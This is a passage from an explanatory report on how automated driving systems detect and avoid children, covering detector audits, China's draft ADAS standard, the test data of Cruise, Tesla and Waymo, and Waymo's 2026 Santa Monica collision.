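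None of the three trials includes an obstructed crossing or a running child. The draft leaves sudden emergencies largely to AEB, which every car must have and which must meet a separate standard. The road trial lasts at least 72 hours. For systems that work on ordinary roads, the route must include dense pedestrian traffic and objects that block the view, so a car might encounter a hidden pedestrian, but only by chance and with a tester ready to take over.

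The draft is stricter about drivers who stop paying attention. The system must warn a driver who looks away from the road for 5 s, and stop the car if the driver ignores a series of further warnings. Testers check this in track trials by closing their eyes. A system that followed these rules would probably have detected the teddy bear in the Dawn Project's 2023 test, but the rules do less to protect a child who steps out suddenly. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 56 m in 5 s, so it could reach the child before the first warning.

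These details may have changed before the standard became final. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reports that MIIT released a later version for comment in April 2026. The 2025 draft applied most requirements to new models immediately and gave models already on sale another year. If the final text keeps that timetable, some new cars could go without these trials until January 2028.

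Regulators and courts have also begun to look more closely at carmakers. In August 2026, China began a one-year enforcement campaign that covers whether carmakers have tested their driver assistance adequately, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules. The following month, the Supreme People's Court confirmed that crash victims can bring claims against a manufacturer when a defect caused the crash, even though the driver is supposed to supervise. Courts can also order companies to hand over the system's records, which could show whether a car that hit a child failed to detect the child or detected them but didn't brake.

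## Studies of how well image detectors find children

When a car hits a child dummy, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the car's software failed to detect the dummy or detected it and braked too late. Researchers have studied detection on its own by running published detectors on street photographs. The two main audits found that detectors miss children more often than adults. The cause of this difference and its effect on the road are less certain.

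### How researchers count a miss

An annotator draws a box around each person in an image and labels the person as an adult or a child. The detector produces its own boxes, each with a confidence score. The miss rate for children is the share of labelled children whose boxes match none of the detector's. Researchers calculate the rate for adults the same way.

The two boxes rarely coincide exactly, so the studies count a person as found if the area the boxes share is more than 50% of the total area they cover together. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).

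Under this rule, the same error in position is more likely to make a small figure count as missed than a large one. Suppose a child's box is 40 pixels wide and the detector's box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 25 pixels of width and together cover 55, so the overlap is 45% and the child counts as missed. For an adult's box 60 pixels wide, the same error gives an overlap of 60%, and the adult counts as found. The software may therefore have located some "missed" children only slightly inaccurately, perhaps well enough to trigger braking.

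The miss rate also depends on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025). When they raised the required confidence from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate of one detector, YOLOv12-S, rose from 6% to 62%. A low threshold finds more people but also causes more false alarms, which the miss rate doesn't measure.

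### The first audit

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) was the first published audit of age bias. It used existing results for 33 detectors on 589 people in the INRIA Person Dataset, a standard collection of urban photographs. Twenty-seven of the detectors, including the 24 best, missed children more often than adults.

The paper gives the average gap between the miss rates for children and adults as 0.04 "percentage points", or 0.07 for the 24 best detectors. These numbers are fractions, so the gaps are 4 and 7 percentage points. The ratios in the paper confirm this. The 24 best detectors missed children about 1.4 times as often as adults, so a gap of 0.07 percentage points would mean they missed fewer than one adult in 500.

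The evidence is limited because only 7% of the 589 people, or about 41, were children. Missing one more child would raise a detector's miss rate for children by about 2.4 percentage points, so the average gap of 4 points represents about two children. All 33 detectors were tested on the same children, so a few difficult pictures could have affected most of the results. Brandão labelled the photographs alone, and they did not show driving situations. Only two of the detectors were deep neural networks, the type that has since replaced the others. Their average gap was larger, at 11 points, but two detectors are too few to establish a pattern.

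### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, used a much larger sample of 8,311 images from four sets of vehicle-camera recordings: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and the American BDD100K. Two annotators labelled the ages of 20,115 people, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden, because their age would be hard to judge. Only 591 of the people were children, though still about 14 times as many as in Brandão's audit.

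Four of the eight detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| Faster RCNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade RCNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
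| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

Li and colleagues summarise this result as a miss rate 20.14% higher for children. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the miss rates for children (43.89%) and adults (23.75%). In relative terms, the children's rate was 85% higher.

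A detector with a small gap in detection between adults and children can still miss many children. CSP had the smallest gap but missed half of the children. Faster RCNN and Cascade RCNN missed children about five times as often as adults, but they found more children than the other detectors did. Cascade RCNN found children more reliably than PRNet found adults.

The overall gap of 20.1 percentage points slightly understates the difference between adults and children in the same lighting. By day, the detectors missed 18.8% of adults and 41.3% of children, a gap of 22.5 points. By night, they missed 37.7% of adults and 63.2% of children, a gap of 25.5 points. The overall gap is smaller because about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared in night images, so darkness raised the adults' overall miss rate more. The night result is less certain because it is based on about 70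 children.

The average gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, because three detectors no longer showed a statistically significant gap in wet weather. But the published rates for rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 children. With so few, even a large gap can be statistically insignificant.

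### Lidar and combined sensors

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and many driverless vehicles use it alongside cameras. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that lidar detectors found more pedestrians than camera detectors did. The camera detectors' performance also depended more on distance and on how large a person appeared, which suggests that lidar might help detect children.

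*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) reported much lower scores for detecting children than for detecting adults. The researchers used nuScenes, a public set of driving data that labels children separately, and scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A lidar detector called CenterPoint scored 81 for adults and 0.1 for children. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) had reported an equally low score for children. A detector that combined lidar and cameras scored 88 for adults and 4.7 for children. The researchers' own method, which runs a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and merges their results, scored 89 for adults and 32 for children.

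To score, a detector has to label a child as a child, not just as a person, so these scores do not mean that lidar fails to pick up children. When any pedestrian label counted, CenterPoint found 95.5% of all pedestrians. Ma and colleagues also found that detectors usually confused rarer kinds of pedestrian with adults. Mislabelling therefore probably explains most of the low score for children. However, adults make up most of the 95.5%, so the share of children found could be much lower.

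Labelling a child as an adult is less serious than failing to detect the child, because a car should brake for both children and adults. But software that cannot tell them apart cannot drive more cautiously around children, a concern that also arose inside the driverless-taxi company Cruise.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the confusion between children and adults arises because a small child close to a camera looks like a tall adult farther away. Lidar measures the distance that would tell them apart, but when the camera and lidar detectors give different labels, their method uses the camera's. The method scored 37 for children within 30 m and 1.5 for those farther away.

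### Why detectors miss more children

The simplest explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults is that children occupy fewer pixels. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. A child of 114 cm, the height of AAA's dummy, looks as tall at 10 m as an adult of 171 cm does at 15 m. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because children also differ from adults in other ways.

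The problem is probably worse at long range, which the audits hardly cover. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a set of thermal and visible-light images, calculates that a child 100 cm tall would appear about 17 or 23 pixels high at 50 m, depending on the thermal sensor. Li and colleagues excluded everyone under 50 pixels, though pixel counts from different cameras are not directly comparable.

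The best way to isolate the effect of size would be to compare adults and children of equal height in the image. If the gap disappeared, children would be harder to detect because they usually occupy fewer pixels. If it remained, something else about children would be making them harder to detect. Neither audit did this. Both set a minimum size, but the adults above it could still be much larger in the image than the children.

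Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, tested whether a neural network recognised some pedestrians poorly because of how they looked or because of where they appeared. They trained the network on simulated street scenes and found two pedestrian figures that it recognised poorly. They then paired each appearance of these figures with one of a well-recognised figure at a similar distance, size, position and visibility. For one figure, the gap in recognition fell from 0.16–0.18 to 0.05 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap had come mostly from the difficult positions in which it appeared. The other figure's gap grew slightly, from 0.18–0.20 to 0.22–0.24, so that figure was probably hard to recognise in itself. The study does not identify either figure as a child, but researchers could apply its method to children.

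An equal-height comparison of children and adults would help engineers find the cause, but an equal-distance comparison is the right measure of danger, because a child 10 m from a car is in as much danger as an adult 10 m away.

Another possible cause is that detectors are trained on too few images of children. Brandão suggests that the best detectors were fitted too closely to data showing mostly adults. Children under 15 made up 18% of France's population but only 7% of the people in the French test images, perhaps partly because many children are at school during the day. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), a paper on a thermal detector for young pedestrians, says that standard datasets lack age labels. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) found only one public dataset that labels children, elderly people and wheelchair users. Without such labels, developers cannot easily count the children in their training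 data or measure how often a detector misses them.

Li and colleagues tried to test whether the imbalance mattered by randomly removing up to 80% of the adults. The gap remained, but they removed adults only from the test images, not the training images. Random removal should leave the adult miss rate about the same, so the experiment shows nothing about training. A proper test would train the same detector with and without extra children and compare the results on the same images. The closest evidence is from Ma and colleagues, who added outside training images and raised the average score for rare classes, including children, from 16.9 to 23.5. That supports the explanation, but the score is not a miss rate and the average covers several other classes.

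Occlusion, where an object hides part of a person, explains little of the gap in Li and colleagues' audit, because they excluded people who were more than slightly hidden. On the road it could widen the gap, since a parked car hides more of a child than of an adult. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate rose by an average of 21 points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12 points for arm and shoulder joints and 5 for an eye, ear or the nose. A low car can hide a child's hips, knees and ankles, leaving only the upper body in view. The overlap rule may exaggerate the effect. If the annotator's box covers the whole body and the detector outlines only the visible upper half, the overlap is at most 50% and the person counts as missed.

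Brandão also proposes that children are harder to detect because they run, sit and bend down more than adults. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people with straight legs close together 7 percentage points more often than people with open legs or bent knees. A running child has open, bent legs, so running alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers did not label children or test crouching, so other poses could still contribute. Their results also suggest that a rigid mannequin with its legs together may be slightly harder to detect than a dummy with moving legs.

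Detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, with a miss rate 3 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6 points higher than for people seen from behind. This puts anyone crossing the road at a disadvantage, adult or child. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, the effects of pose, direction and occlusion remained, so small image size does not explain them.

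### From one image to a whole approach

A car's cameras record many images each second, so missing a child in one image may not matter. If a detector misses a child in 30% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of missing the child in five images in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. At ten images a second, those five images cover half a second.

Real misses are not independent. If a detector misses a child in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, it will probably miss the same child a tenth of a second later. Suppose that 80% of children are easy to detect, with a miss rate of 15% per image, and 20% are hard, with a miss rate of 90%. The average is still 30%, but the chance of five misses in a row is now about 12%, about 50 times higher than if misses were independent. Nearly all of these runs of misses involve the children who are hard to detect. The single-image miss rate is the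 same in both situations, although the second is far more dangerous.

A car captures repeated images of the same pedestrian as it gets closer, so it may have a better chance of detecting them than it would from one image. Brandão's statement that a pedestrian missed by a vehicle's perception system will "most likely" be hit is therefore too strong for a miss in one image, as the paper's list of limitations implies.

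Occasional misses can still delay braking. To avoid false alarms, a system might require three detections in a row before it brakes. If it has a 70% chance of detecting the child in each image, independent of the others, it will detect the child in all of the first three images only 34% of the time. Otherwise it has to wait for more images, and at 30 mph the car travels 1.3 m every tenth of a second.

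This delay matters most in an obstructed crossing. A child standing in plain view on a long, straight road grows larger in the image as the car approaches, and the detector has many chances to find the child. A child who walks out from behind a van may reach the car's path in 0.72 s, which gives the detector about seven images. To measure how well a detector handles such cases, researchers would need to use video and time how long it takes to get from the child's first appearance to a stable detection. The audits used separate images, so they could not measure this.

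### Research detectors and the systems in cars

Li and colleagues tested published research models, not the software in any named car, although they describe their work as a test of autonomous driving systems. The closest link they mention to such software is that YOLOX extends a series of detectors used in Apollo, an automated driving platform. A complete system may also combine several cameras with radar or lidar and track people over time. The audits do not test these functions or the later steps that lead to braking.

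The detectors are also several years old. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included a 2025 model, YOLOv12, but they had no age labels, so they could not measure how often it missed children.

Even among research models, results vary too much to apply to another system. Li and colleagues also compared miss rates by skin tone, using existing labels for the American images. The four pedestrian detectors missed between 43% and 65% of the people in each skin-tone group, while the four general detectors missed between 3% and 8%. At least three of the pedestrian detectors have public versions trained on CityPersons, a European dataset, which may be why they did so badly on American streets. A carmaker's detector, trained on different data, could be much better or worse than any of the eight. A carmaker could find out how often its own detector misses children by labelling the children in its recordings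 and calculating the miss rate at each distance.

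## Developers' own tests and the claims built on them

Developers can measure more than outside testers can, because they have their vehicles' internal records and can rerun a scene thousands of times in simulation. They also decide which results to publish. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, kept its tests with child dummies private until a news site obtained internal documents. Tesla has published detailed results, mostly from ordinary driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has described how it tests emergencies but has published few numerical results.

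### Cruise's internal documents

In November 2023 The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported on internal safety documents from Cruise. Electrek's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* quotes the main findings. In one assessment, Cruise's staff wrote that its vehicles "may not exercise additional care around children" and might need to tell children from adults to be more cautious near the children. According to The Intercept, Cruise also lacked data on how children behave.

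After simulating one of its vehicles driving near a small child, Cruise staff could not rule out that a driverless vehicle would have hit the child. In a test drive at 28 mph, a vehicle's side mirror hit a dummy the size of a toddler, even though the software had detected the dummy. The error came after detection, when the software either misjudged where the dummy would be or left too little room when passing it. One collision is not enough to calculate a pass rate.

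Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had the idea that a car should be more careful around children before Cruise's engineers did. In *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, Korosec (2015) described how Google was teaching its prototypes to recognise children, even in Halloween costumes, and drive more cautiously near them.

Erik Moser, Cruise's director of communications, replied that the company treated children "with the highest safety priority" and that its driverless cars had always outperformed a human benchmark. He said a collision with a child might happen once every 300 million miles, that Cruise had since improved on this figure, and that its vehicles had never hit a child on the road.

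Cruise must have based that estimate on simulation or some other model, not on a count of collisions. Each of its 950 cars would have had to drive about 316,000 miles for the fleet to cover 300 million miles. Outsiders could not check the model's assumptions. The estimate also doesn't contradict the internal documents. A collision rate per mile depends both on how often a car encounters a child in danger and on how it responds. If Cruise's taxis rarely encountered children, the rate could be low even if the taxis drove carelessly near them.

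The crash that stopped Cruise's taxi service involved an adult pedestrian. In October 2023 a human driver hit her in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her more than 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit, calling the vehicles unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting the technology. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Cruise said it had handed over the whole video of the crash immediately, while the department said it received it ten days later and only after asking. Cruise grounded and recalled its entire fleet, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, left in mid-November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

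Federal regulators had little information of their own to compare with Cruise's claims. When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, it called the number of relevant incidents "unknown", according to 404 Media, a technology news site. The site says this was partly because people had no easy way to report unsafe driving by automated vehicles. It also describes a video posted on Reddit in which a Cruise car accelerated into a crosswalk while two women and two children were in it.

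### What Tesla's fixed-route tests count

Tesla named *Article 39* after a provision of European law for technology that does not fit the existing rules. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, says the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. As part of its evidence, Tesla reports more than 230,000 "scenario tests" of FSD with no safety-critical events.

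These tests come from 611 drives between June and November 2025 in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Each city had one fixed route of 28 to 57 km, which Tesla chose for its many difficult features. Tesla says it had not trained FSD on these routes. A scenario test is one encounter with a predefined feature of the road, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk. FSD passes if it gets through safely and legally without the test driver intervening.

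| Road feature | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| School zone | 652 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Street with pedestrian priority | 199 | 3 | 98.5% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

None of the 24 types counts children separately or covers people who step out suddenly. The school-zone tests come closest, but Tesla describes them as testing whether the car keeps to reduced speed limits and is more alert to pedestrians, so a car could pass one without encountering a child.

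The crosswalk tests almost certainly include empty crosswalks. In one city, Tesla counted 704 crosswalks and 16 motorway entries in the rain, and 3,702 crosswalks and 84 motorway entries by day. The ratio is about 44 crosswalks per motorway entry in both cases, which suggests that every drive passed the same 44 crosswalks and that Tesla counted all of them. If it had counted only crosswalks where someone was waiting or crossing, the number would have varied from drive to drive. The 99.7% therefore includes both crosswalks where FSD had to yield and crosswalks where it only had to keep going.

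A 99% pass rate still means nearly four failures per drive, or one every 10 km, because each drive contains about 380 tests. Drivers may have intervened less often than that, because a single intervention at a traffic light could also count as a failure at an intersection. They may also have intervened more often, because Tesla left out interventions between the predefined features. Many of the failures probably involved little danger. FSD did worst at stop signs and at staying out of bus lanes, where a driver might intervene only to avoid breaking the law.

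The test drivers deserve part of the credit for the absence of safety-critical events. If FSD had failed to slow for a pedestrian and the driver had braked in time, the test would have failed without a collision. To find out what FSD would have done alone, Tesla could simulate the seconds after each intervention, as Waymo does.

Tesla has also staged emergencies. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's European test programme included more than 4,500 track scenarios, as well as 13,000 ride-alongs with customers. *Article 39* contains a video of track tests, including emergency braking, but none of its eight studies covers them. Tesla's published evidence does not show how often FSD stops for a child dummy that comes out from behind a parked car, though the company may well know.

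### Collision rates with a driver supervising

Tesla also reports that on North American roads other than highways, cars using FSD in 2025 had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as AEB. The difference was smallest on local access roads, which include residential streets, where cars using FSD had 0.60 major collisions per million miles and the manually driven Teslas had 1.00.

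FSD's advantage on local roads nearly disappears when it is compared with European drivers, who have fewer collisions than American ones. Europeans driving their Teslas manually had 0.62 major collisions per million miles on these roads, compared with 0.60 for FSD, and the difference is not statistically significant. Children probably play and walk to school on local roads more than on other roads.

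Tesla says its comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or how complicated the driving was. These factors could greatly affect the results because owners choose when to switch FSD on. If owners tend to take over on a crowded street outside a school, the hardest miles count as manual driving and FSD looks safer than it is. Tesla accounts for some of this by comparing roads of the same class, and it acknowledges that the results do not establish cause and effect.

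The collision rates also describe FSD together with a supervising driver, so they would change if drivers paid less attention. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC News collected 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or distracted while driving. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives said the taboo had faded as the system improved.

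Collisions with children may be missing from these figures. Tesla gives airbag deployments as its example of a severe collision and near-deployments as its example of a minor one. Both depend on how sharply the car slows down. A 1.8-tonne car that hits a 22 kg child loses only about 1% of its speed, which would not normally set off an airbag. Unless Tesla detects such collisions in another way, a car could seriously injure a child without adding to either rate.

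The comparison with other makes of car is weaker still. Tesla says that government data do not separate highways from other roads the way its own data do, so it split the national collision rate in the proportions it found among manually driven Teslas. The "U.S. average" for city streets is therefore partly an estimate from Tesla's own fleet. Tesla admits that these assumptions could push the figure up or down, but argues that the benefit of FSD is still clear.

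Tesla's engineering fleet drove about a million miles in Europe using FSD without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. This is limited evidence of safety, because European owners driving manually average only about 0.3 major collisions over that distance.

In a Reuters review, researchers said the safety figures Tesla presented to Swedish and Dutch regulators were misleading (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*).

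### The regulators' decisions

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June, says that the authority supplemented Tesla's data with more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on tracks and public roads, and that its experts checked Tesla's statistics. RDW also compared test cars that had driven in Europe using FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it.

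That comparison is more relevant to European roads than the North American collision rates are. In an earlier statement, RDW stressed that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, Tesla's American collision rates and the Dawn Project's American tests are equally weak evidence about whether the European version is safe.

RDW's two statements do not mention a child dummy or give a pass rate for emergency stops. RDW says it cannot always share details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. According to Popa, the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024, and five other countries accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) adds that Tesla redacted its explanations of two fatal American crashes in which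 its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes.

RDW's claims about safety are fairly modest. In April it called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, and by June it was saying "at least as safe". Neither statement compares FSD with an unaided human driver. RDW also said in June that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not explain which incidents would be relevant. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

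The European Union has not yet decided whether to approve FSD across the bloc. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch decision. EU-wide approval requires support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026) reports that Germany's transport minister is in favour. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says that the countries may vote on 15 December, and that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

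### Waymo's simulated emergencies

Waymo tests how its software responds when someone else does something surprising, such as stepping into the road. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, describe the method and the results for the company's launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

To choose the scenarios, engineers list the combinations of road users, road layouts and movements that could lead to a collision where the taxis will operate. They compare the list with crash databases and recordings of human driving, and add complications such as parked vehicles that block the view or low sun. San Francisco has many double-parked delivery trucks, so they added a scenario in which a pedestrian jumps out of the back of one. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them involved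 a pedestrian or cyclist.

The software drives through each scenario in simulation. Most of the scenarios use sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track, so the software has to detect the pedestrian as well as respond. The simulation also includes realistic computing delays.

Waymo then runs the same scenario with a model of an attentive human driver, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The model's response time comes from data on real drivers who were watching the road when a hazard appeared, and it is shorter when the hazard develops faster. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever gives the best outcome. No real driver is that good, because people get distracted and sometimes swerve the wrong way. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model eliminated 84% of the risk of serious injury when it was responding to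 someone else's mistake.

To pass, the software must have no more collisions than the model driver, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It must meet this standard in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, in all the vehicle scenarios combined, and in all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined, so that good results with cars can't offset poor results with pedestrians. The software met the criterion, which is stricter for pedestrians and cyclists because Waymo makes the model driver react faster in those scenarios.

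The test has a stricter rule for children. Waymo normally counts a collision with a pedestrian as a serious-injury event if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 10%, but for a child the threshold is 1.5%. Waymo's injury formula does not include age, and the lower threshold accounts for the greater danger to a child from the lower part of a car's front. The rule implies that some of the scenarios include children, but Kusano and colleagues do not say how many, or how the software performed in them.

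Before each launch, Waymo also checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track. It uses soft mannequins where a collision is possible and lets the car continue even if it hits one. The simulation has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. Kusano and colleagues do not report how many mannequins the cars hit or what sizes the mannequins were, so it is unclear whether the tests include a child dummy.

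An attentive driver is a sensible and demanding standard, but software can meet it and still have collisions. If a child steps out too close for anyone to stop, the software and the model driver both hit the child, and the software has done no worse. Euro NCAP would give such a run few or no points.

The comparison also seems to begin only when the hazard appears. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of Waymo's software braked earlier than the old one, and this shifted the moment at which the model driver began to react. That would happen if the model driver starts with the speed and position Waymo's software has chosen. If so, the test does not show whether a careful person would already have slowed down beside a row of parked cars.

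The same software change shows why collision counts need interpretation. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new one braked harder and earlier but had more simulated collisions, presumably because it was sometimes still in the pedestrian's path when the old version would already have passed. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the software still met the criterion. Waymo may well have been right, but outsiders have to trust its judgement.

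Kusano and colleagues report gaps in Waymo's scenario set. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing, each showing what might have happened if the test driver had not taken over. In 106 of them (25%), the situation was missing from the set, so Waymo added it. The review suggests that even a very large set leaves many situations untested because nobody has thought of them.

The results are from 2022 and do not describe the software Waymo uses now. Waymo does not base its case for safety on this test alone, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents scenario testing as one of several methods. But Waymo also holds much of the evidence from the other methods. After one of its taxis hit a child in Santa Monica, KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quoted Billy Riggs, a professor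 at the University of San Francisco, who criticised the company for not being open enough with its data. He was referring to an earlier incident in which its cars had blocked streets.

### Routine encounters and staged emergencies

FSD passed 99.7% of Tesla's crosswalk tests in Europe and none of the Dawn Project's eight runs in Austin. The software versions differed, but a single version could also produce both results.

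Suppose that a share e of crosswalk encounters are emergencies, in which someone steps out suddenly. Let r be the pass rate in the ordinary encounters and s the pass rate in the emergencies. The overall pass rate P is:

P = (1 − e)·r + e·s

If one encounter in 1,000 is an emergency, a system that handles every ordinary encounter but fails every emergency still passes 99.9% of the time, only 0.1 percentage points less than a system that handles them all. We can therefore learn almost nothing from Tesla's figure about how often its system handles emergencies. In a staged test every run is an emergency, so the pass rate is the share of emergencies the system handles.

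Ordinary encounters are also easier, so a system can handle them well and still fail in an emergency. A pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk is usually in view for much longer than a child who runs out from behind a van. Software that learns by imitating human drivers will also be trained on far more ordinary crosswalks than near-collisions, unless the developer deliberately adds more near-collisions. Tesla says its training data include critical situations most drivers never meet, but only a test can show whether that is enough for the software to handle them.

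A low pass rate in staged emergencies does not necessarily mean that a system is bad. Waymo concentrates on scenarios that are neither easy nor impossible for its model driver, so even excellent software might collide in many of them. Waymo therefore compares the software with the model driver instead of setting a fixed pass rate. The Dawn Project's eight runs had no such benchmark.

Developers could make their results much easier to compare with child-dummy tests. Tesla could distinguish crosswalks where someone was waiting or crossing from empty ones, and report how many of those people were children and how long each was in view. Waymo could publish how often its software and its model driver each hit a child who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and at what speed.

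## Collisions with children on public roads

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run out from behind a stopped SUV, as the dummy does in obstructed-crossing tests, and had only minor injuries. Waymo then published an estimate of the speed at which an attentive human driver would have hit her. Its test reports don't include this kind of comparison.

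### The collision in Santa Monica

Two federal agencies, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), are investigating. The NTSB looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed account, in preliminary findings that draw on video from the school and the taxi. At about 8:30 a.m., the taxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle on the side away from the taxi, moved to its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The taxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The weather was clear and the road dry.

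The girl came from the taxi's left, so she had crossed most of its width when it hit her. If the taxi had arrived a fraction of a second later, she would probably have been out of its path.

The NTSB has not given an impact speed. The figure of "under 6 mph" comes from Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the federal crash report, which lists 6 mph, but Waymo supplied that report too. The figure is plausible because the NTSB found that the taxi stopped almost immediately after the impact, and a car braking hard from 6 mph stops within half a metre.

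The NTSB has not determined a cause for the Waymo crash near Grant Elementary. Newton's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that the NTSB found heavy braking and no sign of speeding, but the preliminary findings contain neither conclusion.

This collision would be rated differently under the different tests described earlier. It would fail the American standard's no-contact test, but an impact at this speed would earn three quarters of the marks in a Euro NCAP run from 60 km/h. The taxi slowed by about 18 km/h, so it might not have met the European Union's requirement to slow by 20 km/h. A car that slowed from 30 to 17 mph would meet that requirement, despite hitting the child almost three times as fast.

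After the impact, the taxi stayed where it was. A remote Waymo employee called 911 and later directed it to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Some cars in Dongchedi's test behaved much worse, driving on after hitting a dummy.

### Waymo's 14 mph claim

Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The difference between 14 and 6 mph comes from a small difference in reaction time. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car slowing from 17 to 6 mph brakes over 3.2 m, and one slowing from 17 to 14 mph brakes over 1.2 m. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2 m difference in 0.26 s. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its taxi began braking about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have.

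Waymo's comparison with a model driver is believable. If the taxi's response delay was 0.3 s, the model driver's was about 0.56 s, which is quick for a person. The drivers in Coley and colleagues' simulator took 0.85 s on average, and a driver with that delay would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph. Waymo's model driver therefore does better than an ordinary driver would.

The exact figure is less reliable. If the model driver had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16 mph. The result therefore depends on when Waymo considers the girl visible and how hard it assumes a person would brake. Waymo's statement includes neither assumption, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

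A slower impact is still a benefit. Monfort and Mueller estimate that an adult hit at 15 mph has a 10% risk of serious injury or death, and the risk for a child may well be higher. But the claim compares only what happens after the girl appears. KQED links the claim to a model in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) that estimates how quickly an attentive person responds once a crash is imminent. If Waymo used that model in the usual way, the hypothetical driver was also travelling at 17 mph when the girl ran out.

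### Would a careful driver have been slower?

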